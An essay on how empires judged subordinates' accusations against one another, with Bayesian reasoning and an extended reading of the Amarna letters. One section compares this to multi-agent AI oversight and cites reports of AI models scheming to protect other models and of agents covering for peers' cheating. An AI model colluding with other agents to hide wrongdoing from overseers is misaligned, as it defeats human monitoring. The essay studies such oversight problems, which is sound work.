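# Overseeing subordinates through their accusations against one another, in empires and among AI agents

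## Learning about subordinates from their rivals

Before the telegraph, the ruler of a large empire governed most of it through vassal kings, governors, generals, tax officials and, later, the employees of trading companies. These subordinates had considerable freedom because letters took weeks or months to reach them. They also wrote most of the reports the ruler relied on, so much of the news about any one subordinate came from another, often a neighbour or colleague who stood to gain from the first one's downfall. Rulers sometimes tolerated subordinates' accusations against one another, sometimes invited them, and in some places required them. Companies now face a similar problem when they run several AI agents side by side. These agents are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents.

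Titles vary widely between empires, so two general terms are useful. The hegemon is the central ruler or governing body, such as a pharaoh, an emperor or a board of directors in London, and depends on others for news of distant places. A delegate is a subordinate who acts for the hegemon with considerable freedom and also sends it reports.

### Why the centre was badly informed

Slow mail was only part of the difficulty. Padrón (2023), reviewing Arndt Brendecke's *Empirical Empire*, a book on Spanish rule in the Americas, emphasizes the king's dependence on intermediaries. To judge well, the king had to be well informed, and for events far away he had to rely on people who slanted their letters to suit their own interests, so faster mail would not have made their reports more reliable.

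Economists call this a principal–agent problem. One party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), the two want different things, and the agent knows more about the situation. Gailmard, in *Agents of Empire*, applies the idea to the English crown and its American colonies. Colonisers might seize land and draw the crown into disputes with other powers. They might want free trade when the crown wanted all produce to go to England, or use their offices to enrich themselves at other colonists' expense. The crown knew little about the colonies' internal politics, and its bureaucracy was too weak to restrain the men in charge. According to Gailmard, the crown responded partly by making colonial legislatures independent of governors, so that people in the colonies would provide the checks. *The Agency Problem of Empire* finds the same problem with the governors who served the British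 Colonial Office, and attributes it to both distance and the time messages took.

Sometimes the hegemon used one set of delegates to watch another. The Royal African Company, an English company that traded in enslaved people, had agents on the West African coast whom it could not observe directly. *(UN)Principled Agents* (2023) analyses 292 letters of instruction that the company issued to its slave-ship captains between 1685 and 1706. The captains were sailing to the coast anyway, so the company could use them to monitor the agents who lived there.

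Brendecke calls the general pattern the "vigilant triangle". The king is at the top, and his subjects along the base write to him about local affairs and attack one another's claims, so that in principle one man's bias offsets another's. Padrón reports that the triangle often failed in practice, because somebody on the periphery gained control of the flow of information or because the colonists found it more profitable to collude than to compete.

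### True charges, false charges and silence

An accusation is a report, true or false, by one delegate that another has done wrong. Suppose the governor of a port is withholding silver he owes the hegemon, and the governor of the next province, who has seen the ledgers, reports this to the capital. His accusation is true. The same accusation would be a fabrication if the port governor had paid in full and the accuser knew this or had no grounds to believe otherwise.

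A selective report is harder to catch, because every statement in it may be true. The neighbour writes that the port's garrison has mutinied, but leaves out that he had borrowed the soldiers' pay and never returned it. Strategic silence means not reporting known wrongdoing because speaking would do the informant more harm than good. A customs clerk at the port knows about the silver but says nothing, because the governor opens the outgoing mail and the clerk has a family to protect. He fears retaliation, which is harm to an informant by the accused or the accused's allies. Collusion is an understanding among delegates to hide wrongdoing from the hegemon. It can be unspoken, as when both governors keep back silver and neither questions the other's accounts.

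Several of these look the same from the capital. A true accusation and a fabricated one may match word for word, and an honest province, a frightened one and a colluding one all send no complaints. To tell them apart, the hegemon needs an independent check, meaning evidence from a source that is neither the accuser nor the accused and gains nothing from the verdict. A treasury clerk comes close if he travels from the capital to count the silver, goes home afterward, and earns the same salary whatever he finds.

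An accusation made out of spite can still be true, and spite may be the only reason the hegemon hears anything at all. In *Denunciation and Social Control*, Bergemann (2017) distinguishes two ways authorities obtain denunciations. They can threaten or reward people, who then denounce others to satisfy the authorities, or they can simply be willing to listen, and people will denounce rivals to hurt them and rise relative to them. Bergemann compares the early Spanish Inquisition with Russia under the first Romanovs and concludes that control was most effective where the authorities left people freest to choose their targets.

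Accusations can help a hegemon control its governors, though, even when they are a poor source of knowledge about them. Bergemann points out that widespread denouncing deters wrongdoing whatever the denouncers' motives, and historians of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union have found that the authorities' own investigations exposed many denunciations as false. A hegemon that only wants its governors to be afraid may be satisfied with this, but one that has to decide which governor to dismiss also needs to know which accusations are true.

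### What an accusation is worth

How much a hegemon should believe a rival's accusation depends partly on how often rivals accuse loyal delegates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 delegates are disloyal, and that each delegate has a hostile rival. These rivals accuse 90% of the disloyal delegates, but also 60% of the loyal ones. The hegemon receives 90 true accusations and 540 false ones, so an accusation raises the probability that a delegate is disloyal from 10% to about 14%. If careful rivals accused the same share of disloyal delegates but only 10% of loyal ones, there would be 90 true accusations and 90 false ones, and an accusation would raise the probability to 50%.

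The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a report is if the accused is guilty than if the accused is innocent. For the hostile rival it is 90/60, or 1.5. For the careful one it is 90/10, or 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds of guilt after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

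A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, which is one chance in seven, or 14%. Multiplying them by 9 instead gives even odds, or 50%.

The same rule applies to silence. A hostile rival stays silent about 10% of the disloyal and 40% of the loyal, a ratio of one quarter, so his silence lowers the probability of disloyalty from 10% to about 3%. Suppose a colluding rival reports 20% of the disloyal and 10% of the loyal. He is then silent about 80% of the disloyal and 90% of the loyal, so the hegemon learns almost nothing from his silence, which lowers the probability only to 9%.

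| Rival | Accuses the disloyal | Accuses the loyal | Disloyalty after an accusation | Disloyalty after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Colluding | 20% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

The hostile rival complains in 63% of all cases, so he is most informative when he doesn't complain. An accusation from the colluding rival is slightly better evidence than one from the hostile rival, because the colluding rival accuses so few innocent delegates, but he also fails to mention 80 of the 100 disloyal ones.

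These percentages are invented, and in a real empire they would depend on the rules. For instance, a larger share of loyal delegates will face charges where witnesses are cheap to bribe and false accusation carries no penalty.

Even weak accusations can help the hegemon decide whom to inspect. If it can make 100 inspections and picks delegates at random, it will visit about 10 disloyal ones. If it picks from those accused by hostile rivals, it will visit about 14, and from those accused by careful rivals, 50. The inspection then provides most of the evidence. If an auditor finds a shortfall in 80% of disloyal cases and 5% of loyal ones, a shortfall has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability that a delegate accused by a hostile rival is disloyal from 14% to about 73%. This holds only if the auditor is independent of both the accuser and the accused, which was a large assumption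 in a distant province.

### When several accusers agree

Rulers often assumed that if two or three people made the same accusation, there was probably something in it. Whether that is right depends on how the accusers came to agree. Two accusations are independent if, given the delegate's actual guilt or innocence, one makes the other no more likely. If a second hostile rival, as reliable as the first, independently accuses the same delegate, the odds of guilt go from 1:6 to 1:4, and the probability rises from 14% to 20%. It would take six such accusers in all to make guilt more likely than not. If the second rival merely repeats the first, he would have written the same letter whether the delegate was guilty or innocent. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 14% however many others copy the letter.

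Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, separate three ways witnesses can depend on each other. They may share evidence, as when two governors rely on the same runaway clerk. They may confer, so that one writes after reading the other's letter. Or they may share a background, having come up through the same household or faction and learned to distrust the same people. All three can produce the same agreement in their letters to the court. According to the studies that Pilditch and colleagues review, people judge shared backgrounds fairly well but tend to overlook how much is redundant when witnesses draw on the same evidence.

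Witnesses who have conferred sometimes provide more information than independent ones, particularly if they end up disagreeing. For example, a governor's report deserves a careful reading when he contradicts a patron he normally echoes. But the hegemon cannot always calculate how to allow for dependence among witnesses. The usual mathematical tool, a diagram of which sources influence which, works for a handful of witnesses. Pilditch and colleagues argue that in its current form it cannot, even in principle, represent a group whose members all talk to one another, as the officials of a province generally do.

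Lawyers had rules of thumb for both problems long before anyone wrote down the algebra. A passage of the Digest, the sixth-century compilation of Roman law, says in the Ames Foundation's English text to consider whether a witness might speak for gain and whether he is an enemy of the person he testifies against. These questions in effect test how readily he would accuse an innocent person. Another Ames Foundation text lists enmity, corruption and giving "a premeditated and single speech" among the grounds for objecting to witnesses. The last is presumably a ground for objection because witnesses who have settled on one story beforehand count as one witness.

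### The parallel among AI agents

AI agents are in a similar position when several work side by side and each is able or instructed to report the others to a human or another model. In an experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), three agents shared a chat with a fourth that followed a script. Each of the three had its own coding task and finished with a report to the user, in which it could mention that the fourth had admitted to cheating. Other arrangements place one agent over another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes businesses where a "manager" agent supervises and assesses another agent's work. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched software for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings,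 while a separate arbiter agent made the final decisions. A lack of independence between accusers is a greater worry with agents than with governors, because agents that run on the same model tend to behave alike. In another Anthropic trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. For a similar reason, Anderson advises in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a monitor should always be a different model from the ones it watches, ideally from a different model family.

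### The empires and their archives

Several empires come close to isolating a single incentive for informants, though none offers a clean experiment. Egypt's vassals in the fourteenth century BC wrote to win the pharaoh's favour and his soldiers against their neighbours. Assyrian officials had sworn to denounce disloyalty, so keeping quiet was an offence. Persian and Roman deputies served beside the men they might accuse and could hope to gain from their fall. In Spanish America people could complain openly, above all when an official's term ended and he had less power to hurt them. Qing officials wrote to the Chinese emperor in secret. In Bengal under Warren Hastings, the East India Company's governor-general, an accuser had good reason to fear the man he accused. These incentives overlap, since an Assyrian official could be ambitious as well as afraid, but the emphasis differs enough to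 make the cases worth comparing.

The surviving records over-represent quarrels that reached the centre. This is well documented for Spain, where the crown's enormous archive grew largely out of petitions and disputes in which colonists tried to persuade the king and damage their opponents' reputations, according to a review of Brendecke's book in the history magazine Not Even Past. Disputes that officials settled privately produced no file, and neither did successful collusion or complaints that a clerk decided not to write. The other empires' records seem likely to have the same slant, since in every case somebody had to decide that a letter was worth sending. Accidents of survival make the problem worse. Even for a twentieth-century police force like the Gestapo, Bergemann notes, most of the files no longer exist.

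This limits what historians can calculate about the past. They can count the accusations in an archive and sometimes establish which were true. To calculate the percentages in the table above, they would also have to count the cases in which a rival knew of wrongdoing and said nothing, and the loyal delegates whom nobody accused. Those cases are the least likely to have left records.

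## Egypt and its vassals in the Amarna letters

A large collection of accusations among a ruler's subordinates survives from el-Amarna, the site on the Nile where the pharaoh Akhenaten built a short-lived capital. Around 1887, local people digging in the ruins found clay tablets written in cuneiform, most of them in a form of Babylonian that courts across the Near East used for diplomacy. Moran (1992), in *The Amarna Letters*, counts 382 tablets, of which 350 are letters or inventories that went with letters. Lauinger and Yoder (2024), in *The Amarna Letters*, a newer edition covering only Syria and the Levant, date the letters to about 1358–1325 BC. This period covers the last years of Amenhotep III, the reign of his son Akhenaten and part of Tutankhamun's. Scholars cite each tablet by a number with the prefix EA, for el-Amarna.

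About forty of the letters concern kings who dealt with Egypt as equals. The rest concern the city-states of Syria and Palestine, most of whose rulers were Egyptian vassals. Scribes usually called these rulers "mayors", though some also held the title of king. According to Moran, the mayors paid tribute, supplied labour for the pharaoh's lands, protected caravans and fed Egyptian troops on the march. The pharaoh placed a few Egyptian commissioners over them, who lived in the garrison towns of Gaza in the south, Sumur on the coast north of Byblos, and Kumidu in the Beqaa valley. The pharaoh was the hegemon, and the mayors and commissioners were his delegates.

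Moran thought most mayors wrote only when the pharaoh had written first. The court also asked for news. Abi-Milku, the ruler of Tyre, twice quotes the pharaoh ordering him to write whatever he has heard (EA 149 and EA 151). Zimredda, who ruled Sidon, just up the coast, received a similar request (EA 145). Tyre and Sidon were enemies, so the court was in effect asking each ruler to inform on the other.

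### Rib-Hadda against Abdi-Ashirta

Rib-Hadda, who ruled Byblos, a port in what is now Lebanon, was by far the most persistent accuser. Moran attributes 67 tablets to him (EA 68–95, EA 101–138 and EA 362), about a fifth of those that survive from the vassals. His first great enemy was Abdi-Ashirta, who was building a new state called Amurru north of Byblos. Abdi-Ashirta drew support from the 'Apiru, a name for people who had fallen out of settled society and often lived as raiders or hired soldiers. Rib-Hadda used the word for nearly anyone on Abdi-Ashirta's side.

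The charges are serious and often specific. Rib-Hadda writes that Abdi-Ashirta urged the people of Ammiya to kill their ruler and join the 'Apiru (EA 73, EA 74), and that they did so (EA 75). Abdi-Ashirta then reportedly gathered his troops in a temple and proposed to drive every mayor out of the country. Rib-Hadda quotes this speech at length but does not explain how he learned of it. He does give grounds for another charge, that Abdi-Ashirta ordered an attack on him. He writes that he killed a man who attacked him with a bronze dagger, but that a second man, whom he recognised, escaped to Abdi-Ashirta (EA 81). His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a fugitive from Byblos would naturally run to its ruler's chief enemy.

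Abdi-Ashirta, however, claimed to be guarding all of Amurru for the pharaoh, and he invited the pharaoh to ask the commissioner Pahanate whether this was true (EA 60). When Pahanate himself accused him of being an enemy of Egypt, he replied that troops from Shehlal had attacked Sumur while it was almost undefended. He said he had hurried there from Irqata, found only four men left in the palace, and saved their lives (EA 62). He added that the mayors were lying about him and that Pahanate kept listening to them. The tablet is badly damaged, so parts of this account rest on words that Moran restored. Rib-Hadda also placed Abdi-Ashirta inside the Egyptian headquarters at Sumur, but said he had slept in the pharaoh's bedchamber and opened the treasure room (EA 84).

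Rib-Hadda also names Pahanate, whose name his scribe spells differently, as a man who knows how dire Byblos's situation is (EA 68). Accuser and accused were both appealing to the same witness, and the pharaoh could have learned a good deal by questioning him. Perhaps he did, but Egyptian officials presumably reported in Egyptian, and the surviving tablets come from the office that handled foreign languages. Most of the royal records, which dealt with business in Egyptian, are missing, so historians can read the vassals' allegations but hardly any of what the commissioners reported about them.

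The court did not ignore Rib-Hadda altogether. In EA 92 he acknowledges that the pharaoh had written to the rulers of Beirut, Sidon and Tyre, telling them to help him when he asked, but none of them came when he did. Egypt eventually acted against Abdi-Ashirta. In EA 108, written to Akhenaten some years later, Rib-Hadda recalls that the pharaoh's father listened to his letter and sent archers, who took Abdi-Ashirta. He retells this in EA 117, adding that a small force had come first and that he had asked for a larger one. How Abdi-Ashirta died is unclear. Rib-Hadda writes in EA 101 only that "they" have killed him.

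Abdi-Ashirta's removal is good evidence that at least some of the accusations were true, or that the court had come to believe them. It did not bring peace to Byblos. His sons soon took Ullassa and other towns (EA 104) and besieged Sumur by land while ships from the island of Arwad blockaded it (EA 105). Rib-Hadda began to accuse Aziru, the ablest of the sons, as he had accused Abdi-Ashirta.

### The pharaoh tires of Rib-Hadda

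By this time Rib-Hadda had a reputation for writing too often. In EA 106 he quotes a question that Moran thinks came from one of the pharaoh's letters: "Why does Rib-Hadda keep sending a tablet this way to the palace?" The pharaoh had apparently also remarked that Rib-Hadda was more distraught about Sumur than his fellow mayors were. Similar complaints appear in EA 117 and EA 124, where the pharaoh tells him he writes more than all the other mayors. Rib-Hadda seems to have answered one royal letter with nine of his own.

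The pharaoh had some reason to discount these letters. If a mayor writes every year that his city is about to fall, his letter is about as likely in a safe year as in a disastrous one, so it is very weak evidence of danger. Rib-Hadda made this worse by repeating himself. He compares himself to "a bird in a trap" in EA 74, 78, 79 and 90, and uses the same comparison for his peasants in EA 81 and for Sumur in EA 105 and 116. In EA 74, 75, 81, 85 and 90 he reports, in almost the same words each time, that his people have sold their sons and daughters for grain. An official comparing two of these tablets could not tell from the tone whether the situation had changed.

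The pharaoh could have learned more from the lists of towns in Rib-Hadda's letters than from his unchanging complaints. In EA 74 Rib-Hadda says that he still holds Byblos and two other towns. In EA 81 he has only Byblos and Batruna, in EA 88 Abdi-Ashirta has taken Batruna, and in EA 91 only Byblos is left. A passing messenger could have checked these claims, and they would have shown a real decline. The sequence should be treated with some caution, because the tablets are undated and the order of their numbers is partly the work of a modern editor, J. A. Knudtzon. Moran considers that order less secure than Knudtzon's assignment of letters to cities.

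Rib-Hadda answered the pharaoh's question by explaining that the other mayors wrote less because they still had their cities and were at peace (EA 118, EA 124). He was most frank in EA 362, where he said that none of the other mayors wanted Egyptian archers to come out, because they had peace, while he wanted them because he was in distress. He was admitting an interest in what he reported, but he was also giving the pharaoh a reason not to treat the other mayors' silence as good news. Some of them may have had nothing to report. Others, on Rib-Hadda's account, had come to terms with Aziru, and their ships now went wherever they pleased (EA 126). All of them had to feed any Egyptian troops who came, so even a loyal mayor might prefer not to summon an army over somebody else's quarrel.

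Rib-Hadda also appealed to his record. In EA 117 he reminded the pharaoh that Abdi-Ashirta had fallen just as he said, and asked why anyone should now call his words treacherous. If the pharaoh listened, Abdi-Ashirta's son Aziru would fall too. One confirmed accusation does make an accuser more credible, but how much more depends on how many of his other accusations were wrong, and Rib-Hadda had accused a great many people. They included the rulers of Beirut and Sidon and an Egyptian commissioner, Pihura, whose hired men had killed some of Rib-Hadda's people and taken three others to Egypt (EA 122, EA 123).

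The court's doubts had consequences inside Byblos. Rib-Hadda's household, including his wife, urged him to ally with Aziru's family, but he refused (EA 136). While he was away visiting the ruler of Beirut, a messenger returned from Egypt without troops. Rib-Hadda's younger brother took this as proof that he had no support there, and shut him out of the city (EA 137). Rib-Hadda, now old and ill, wrote from Beirut asking the pharaoh to restore him. His rivals could see that no garrison ever arrived, so they learned from each unanswered request how little they had to fear.

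### Pestilence, grain and property

Rib-Hadda was right about Amurru, but that did not make him a candid informant. He once refused to let men from Sumur into Byblos, saying there was a pestilence in Sumur. An Egyptian general, who wanted some of the pharaoh's donkeys, was not convinced, and asked in EA 96 whether the pestilence affected men or donkeys. He told Rib-Hadda to find the donkeys and said he was writing to the pharaoh about him.

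In EA 362, Rib-Hadda denies that there is disease in the region. Somebody at court had reported a pestilence there, which would have been a reason to keep the archers at home. Rib-Hadda replies that there is none and that it ended long ago, and asks the pharaoh not to listen to other men. This denial and his mention of disease in the other letter may both have been true when he made them, since years could separate the two letters. Still, each served his interests, because disease excused him from a duty in the other letter and would have kept the archers away in this one.

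His dealings with the commissioner Yanhamu show a similar pattern. When Yanhamu said he had already supplied Byblos with grain, Rib-Hadda disputed it and demanded to know what he had been given (EA 85). Later he wanted Yanhamu posted to Sumur, calling him a wise man whom everyone loved (EA 106), and then described him as the pharaoh's most loyal servant (EA 118). Yanhamu may have changed, or Rib-Hadda may have learned more about him, but Rib-Hadda also needed a friendly commissioner more than he had before.

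Rib-Hadda accuses Yapah-Hadda, a ruler connected with Beirut, of siding with Aziru (EA 114, EA 116). The two were also in a lawsuit, in which Rib-Hadda says that Yapah-Hadda has seized his ships and is holding a large amount of his property. The pharaoh had good reason to wonder whether Rib-Hadda was alleging disloyalty to win the property dispute. Rib-Hadda seems to have anticipated this, for he repeatedly offers to let the pharaoh keep the goods (EA 105, EA 116, EA 119). The offer removed one motive for lying, but he still had another, because a verdict against Yapah-Hadda would ruin an enemy no matter who got the ships.

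Rib-Hadda also threatened to do what he accused others of doing. In EA 83 he wrote that if the pharaoh did not reply, he would make an alliance with Abdi-Ashirta, as Yapah-Hadda and Zimredda had done, and stay alive. He was probably bluffing, since he later resisted his own family's pressure to make such an alliance. But a pharaoh who read the letter could reasonably ask how different Rib-Hadda was from the men he denounced.

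### Aziru's defence

Aziru blamed Egyptian officials. In EA 157 he tells the pharaoh that he had wanted to serve him from the beginning, but that the officials at Sumur would not let him. He asks for troops in case the Hittites, who were expanding from Anatolia into Syria, attack. He also cultivated friends at court, including Tutu, an official whose part in diplomacy Federico Zangani examined in a 2022 article. Aziru writes to Tutu as a son to a father, offers him whatever he may want, and asks him not to let treacherous men slander Aziru before the pharaoh (EA 158). Rib-Hadda had less to offer. When the official Amanappa asked him for copper, he swore he had none (EA 77).

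Many others agreed with Rib-Hadda about Aziru. The citizens of Tunip, an inland city, wrote that Aziru had done as he pleased in Sumur and would soon do the same to them (EA 59). Abi-Milku of Tyre and Akizzi, the ruler of Qatna in central Syria, also accused him. So did Ili-rapih, who ruled Byblos after Rib-Hadda and was probably the brother who drove him out (EA 140). Even Yapah-Hadda complained that everything from Byblos to Ugarit had gone over to Aziru and that grain could not get into Sumur (EA 98). Yapah-Hadda can hardly have been Aziru's ally when he wrote that, so either Rib-Hadda was wrong about him or he changed sides.

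This agreement is stronger evidence than repeated letters from Byblos. Yapah-Hadda and Ili-rapih had no wish to help Rib-Hadda, and Tunip and Qatna were far removed from his quarrels. The accusers were not fully independent, since they all feared the same neighbour and several wanted Egyptian soldiers. Still, Aziru would have been very unlikely to attract all these charges if he had behaved as a loyal vassal.

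The pharaoh's view appears in EA 162, a long letter to Aziru. Rib-Hadda had spent years denouncing Aziru, but in exile he promised him silver to put him back in Byblos. Aziru instead handed Rib-Hadda over to other local rulers, and he probably died soon afterwards. The pharaoh reproaches Aziru for this and asks why, if he was a loyal servant, he had not denounced Rib-Hadda to the palace as soon as he received the offer. The pharaoh thus treated keeping quiet about another man's approach as a fault in itself, and the Assyrian kings later made reporting such approaches a sworn duty.

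The pharaoh then compares Aziru's letters with what he has heard from others. He says that not everything Aziru wrote was true, and that Aziru is at peace with the ruler of Qadesh, whom Egypt is fighting, and eats and drinks with him. The pharaoh does not name his informant, but he treats the report as true. He promises Aziru favour if he serves loyally and threatens him and his whole family with death by the axe if he does not. He also demands that Aziru come to Egypt or send his son. Moran takes the surviving tablet to be an office copy, so the letter itself was probably sent.

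Aziru had already put off the journey to Egypt several times. In EA 161 he explained that he had been in Tunip when the pharaoh's envoy came, and that he had hurried after the envoy but failed to catch up. In other letters he said he could not leave while the Hittite king was nearby. He eventually went, and the Egyptians kept him so long that his family wrote anxiously about his return (EA 169). They let him go, and he later abandoned his loyalty to Egypt in favour of the Hittites (*Pharaoh and His Vassals in Canaan*, 2025) and became their vassal.

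His accusers were right that he was seizing towns and dealing with Egypt's enemies, but his defection does not prove that he had always meant to leave. By the time he defected, Hittite troops were operating on his borders and the Egyptians had held him for an uncomfortable period. Either might have persuaded him to defect, since until then he had kept his options open with both sides.

### Tyre, Sidon and the southern rulers

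The pharaoh ordered Abi-Milku of Tyre to report what he heard, and Abi-Milku used his reports to accuse his rivals. His city stood on an island and depended on the mainland town of Usu for water and wood, and Zimredda of Sidon had taken Usu from him. In EA 149 he quotes the pharaoh's instruction, then immediately accuses Zimredda, Aziru and the men of Arwad of exchanging oaths and assembling forces to capture Tyre. In EA 147 he writes that Zimredda tells Aziru every day whatever he hears from Egypt.

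EA 151 is a more useful kind of report. Abi-Milku tells the pharaoh that the king of a land called Danuna has died and his brother has succeeded him peacefully, that fire has destroyed half the palace at Ugarit, and that no Hittite troops are about. He then complains of Zimredda's injustices. Abi-Milku had no obvious stake in the fire or the Danuna succession, and the court could compare his accounts of them with reports from merchants and other rulers. If they proved accurate, the pharaoh could conclude that Abi-Milku had good sources, but not that he was fair to Zimredda, since he could report distant events truthfully and still slander a neighbour. In EA 144, Zimredda presented himself as a loyal ruler who had lost towns to the 'Apiru and was preparing for the pharaoh's archers.

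In the south, vassals accused one another. Labayu, who ruled Shechem in the central hills, drew the most complaints from his neighbours, and the pharaoh passed their charges on to him. His replies are unusually bold. In EA 252 he protests that someone has slandered him and remarks that even an ant bites the hand that strikes it. In EA 254 he says that he has never withheld tribute or refused a commissioner's request, and that his only crime was to enter Gezer. He asks why the pharaoh seizes his possessions but not those of Milkilu, Gezer's ruler. He then declares that he would put a dagger in his own heart if the pharaoh ordered it.

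Labayu's death did not end the quarrels. Shuwardata, the ruler of Gath, told the pharaoh that Abdi-Heba of Jerusalem had bribed the town of Qeltu to desert him and was now "another Labayu" (EA 280). Abdi-Heba wrote that Shuwardata and Milkilu had brought in troops from Gezer, Gath and Qeltu and seized the town of Rubutu (EA 290). Each accused the other of similar aggression in the same region. Yet at some other time they fought on the same side. In EA 366, Shuwardata reports that only he and Abdi-Heba had been at war with the 'Apiru before two northern rulers came to help. Their letters are therefore better evidence of who was allied with whom at the time than of anyone's lasting loyalty.

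Abdi-Heba also had to defend himself against accusations. He argues in EA 286 that he had no reason to rebel, because he owed his position to the pharaoh's strong arm and not to his father or mother. He says people slandered him because he had asked a commissioner why the commissioner loved the 'Apiru and hated the mayors. In postscripts to four of his letters (EA 286–289), he asked the Egyptian scribe who would read them out to put his case to the pharaoh in good words. A vassal needed the goodwill of the officials who handled his dealings with the pharaoh, and any of them might favour one vassal over another.

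### What the pharaoh could check

The vassals themselves proposed many ways to test their claims. In EA 74, Rib-Hadda told the pharaoh to search his father's tablets for any time when a ruler of Byblos had been disloyal, and named Egyptians now at court who had seen Rib-Hadda's situation, among them Amanappa. He also asked the pharaoh to fetch and examine Ha'ip, an official at Sumur (EA 107), and to send a commissioner to judge between him and Yapah-Hadda (EA 113, EA 116, EA 117). Shuwardata asked for an inquiry into whether he had taken even one man, ox or donkey from Abdi-Heba (EA 280). An informant who invites inspection takes a risk if he is lying, so such offers count slightly in his favour, though less if he expects nobody to come.

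Commissioners were the obvious people to send, because they knew the country and did not compete with the mayors for towns. Rib-Hadda recalls that the commissioner at Sumur used to decide disputes between the mayors, but says that no mayor listens to the commissioner any more (EA 118). Commissioners were also not fully independent. Mayors accused them of taking sides, as Rib-Hadda accused Pihura, and Abdi-Heba complained that Nubian soldiers of the Egyptian garrison had broken into his house and almost killed him (EA 287). An official who had behaved badly in a province was unlikely to report favorably on the mayor who had complained about it.

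The commissioners were also vulnerable. Rib-Hadda writes in EA 106 that the commissioner at Sumur is dead, and in EA 129 he accuses the sons of Abdi-Ashirta of killing a commissioner called Pewuru. Sumur fell after that. De Magistris (2023) argues in *A Tale of Two Cities* that Kumidu became an Egyptian centre only after Sumur's fall, probably to take over its administrative role. If so, Egypt lost its post on the northern coast when it most needed to know what Aziru was doing there, and the replacement was inland, across a mountain range.

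News from the coast was also becoming expensive. Rib-Hadda paid a man 13 shekels of silver and a pair of mantles to take a royal tablet into besieged Sumur by night (EA 112). He later reported that his enemies had blocked all the roads (EA 114) and begged the pharaoh to leave an Egyptian named Amanmassa with him, because otherwise he would have nobody to carry his letters (EA 113). The men he accused could therefore cut off his letters, and if the letters suddenly stopped, the pharaoh might not have known whether Byblos was at peace or completely blockaded.

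The pharaoh could summon an accused ruler to Egypt and question him away from his army and friends, where he was at the court's mercy. One mayor wrote to another, who was apparently detained there, that he could not leave because his reputation with the pharaoh was bad (EA 97). Aziru had good reason to hesitate, given this risk. When a ruler refused to come, the court depended on local men to deliver him. According to Biridiya, the ruler of Megiddo, Labayu's neighbours captured him, and Surata of Acre promised to send him to Egypt by ship but took a ransom and let him go (EA 245). Other men killed Labayu soon afterwards, before Biridiya could catch up with him. This is Biridiya's account, and he had an interest in blaming Surata for losing a prisoner whom the pharaoh wanted alive.

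### Why Egypt did so little

Historians long attributed the pharaoh's inaction to neglect. They thought Akhenaten was absorbed in his religious reforms, above all the worship of the sun disc, and let the empire fall apart while Rib-Hadda pleaded for archers. Moran says this view was once common and cites arguments against it by Mario Liverani and others. One difficulty for the view is a group of letters in which vassals from north to south report preparing supplies for Egyptian troops. Many scholars, Moran says, connect these letters with a planned campaign in Syria against the Hittites, though Liverani thinks they refer to a routine yearly visit to collect tribute. If Akhenaten was planning such a campaign, he was not ignoring Syria, even if the campaign did nothing for Byblos.

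Eric Cline's recent book *Love, War, and Diplomacy* counts 246 kings and vassal rulers in the letters and 464 connections among them, according to The Past's review. Akhenaten and Burna-Buriash II of Babylon shared more contacts with each other than either shared with anyone else. The review treats this as evidence that Akhenaten took more interest in foreign affairs than historians used to think. This is some evidence against neglect, but it is indirect. A diagram of who was in touch with whom does not show what the pharaoh did about any of the letters, and a king who took great interest in Babylon could still have taken very little in Byblos.

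Another possibility is that the pharaoh left the vassals to quarrel on purpose. Their wars did Egypt little harm as long as tribute arrived and the roads stayed open, and mayors who were busy fighting each other could not easily unite against him. The southern letters fit this well. In one, Shuwardata says that the pharaoh had given him permission to make war on Qeltu (EA 280). A deliberate policy would also explain which accusations the court acted on. Rib-Hadda links Abdi-Ashirta with Mittani, then the leading power in northern Syria, and mentions the tribute Abdi-Ashirta had to pay there (EA 90, EA 101). In EA 162, the pharaoh is angry about Aziru's friendship with an enemy ruler as well as his treatment of an exile. If the court cared mainly about vassals who dealt with foreign powers, it had reason to ignore most local charges.

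The silence may also be partly an accident of which letters survive. Nearly all the tablets are letters Egypt received. Only six or seven are from the pharaoh to vassals, and Moran thinks somebody forgot to send most of these. Clerks seem to have kept few copies of such letters, so a missing reply does not show that nobody wrote one. Rib-Hadda quotes royal letters that are now lost, including the orders to his neighbours in EA 92, a request for boxwood in EA 126 and an assurance in EA 129 that troops had set out. The citizens of Tunip say they wrote for twenty years without receiving a word (EA 59), but Moran takes "twenty years" to mean a long time. They also say their messengers had stayed in Egypt, so there may have been nobody to carry a reply.

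Vassals could misunderstand even the replies that reached them. Moran reports Liverani's view that the pharaoh and his vassals constantly misunderstood one another, both in language and in politics. A likely example is the order to "guard yourself", a standard phrase in royal letters. Most mayors answered that they were doing so, but Rib-Hadda treated it as a question about resources and repeatedly asked what he was supposed to guard himself with (EA 112, EA 117, EA 125). He may have read an Egyptian scribe's formula as a refusal. De Magistris describes the letters as administrative briefs about short-term needs, which is another reason not to read them as a full account of Egyptian policy.

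Of these explanations, simple neglect fits the evidence least well. Deliberate non-interference explains much of what happened in the south, where no quarrel among the mayors seriously threatened Egyptian control, but it does not explain the loss of Sumur. Sumur was an Egyptian headquarters with a commissioner and a garrison, so even a pharaoh content to let his vassals fight each other had good reason to keep it. Rib-Hadda warned for years that it would fall, and at one point the pharaoh replied by asking why he wrote so often. After Aziru took the town, the pharaoh was reduced to telling him to rebuild it.

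## Assyria and the sworn duty to denounce

Almost seven centuries after the pharaoh reproached Aziru for not denouncing Rib-Hadda, the kings of Assyria made their subjects swear to report disloyalty, so anyone who kept quiet broke an oath to the gods. They ruled most of the Middle East from what is now northern Iraq, through about seventy provincial governors and dozens of client kings.

The Assyrians called this kind of oath an *adê*, which translators render as "treaty", "covenant" or "loyalty oath". According to Radner, in *The Trials of Esarhaddon*, people drank water during the ceremony, believing that it carried the oath into their bodies and would stop them from breaking it.

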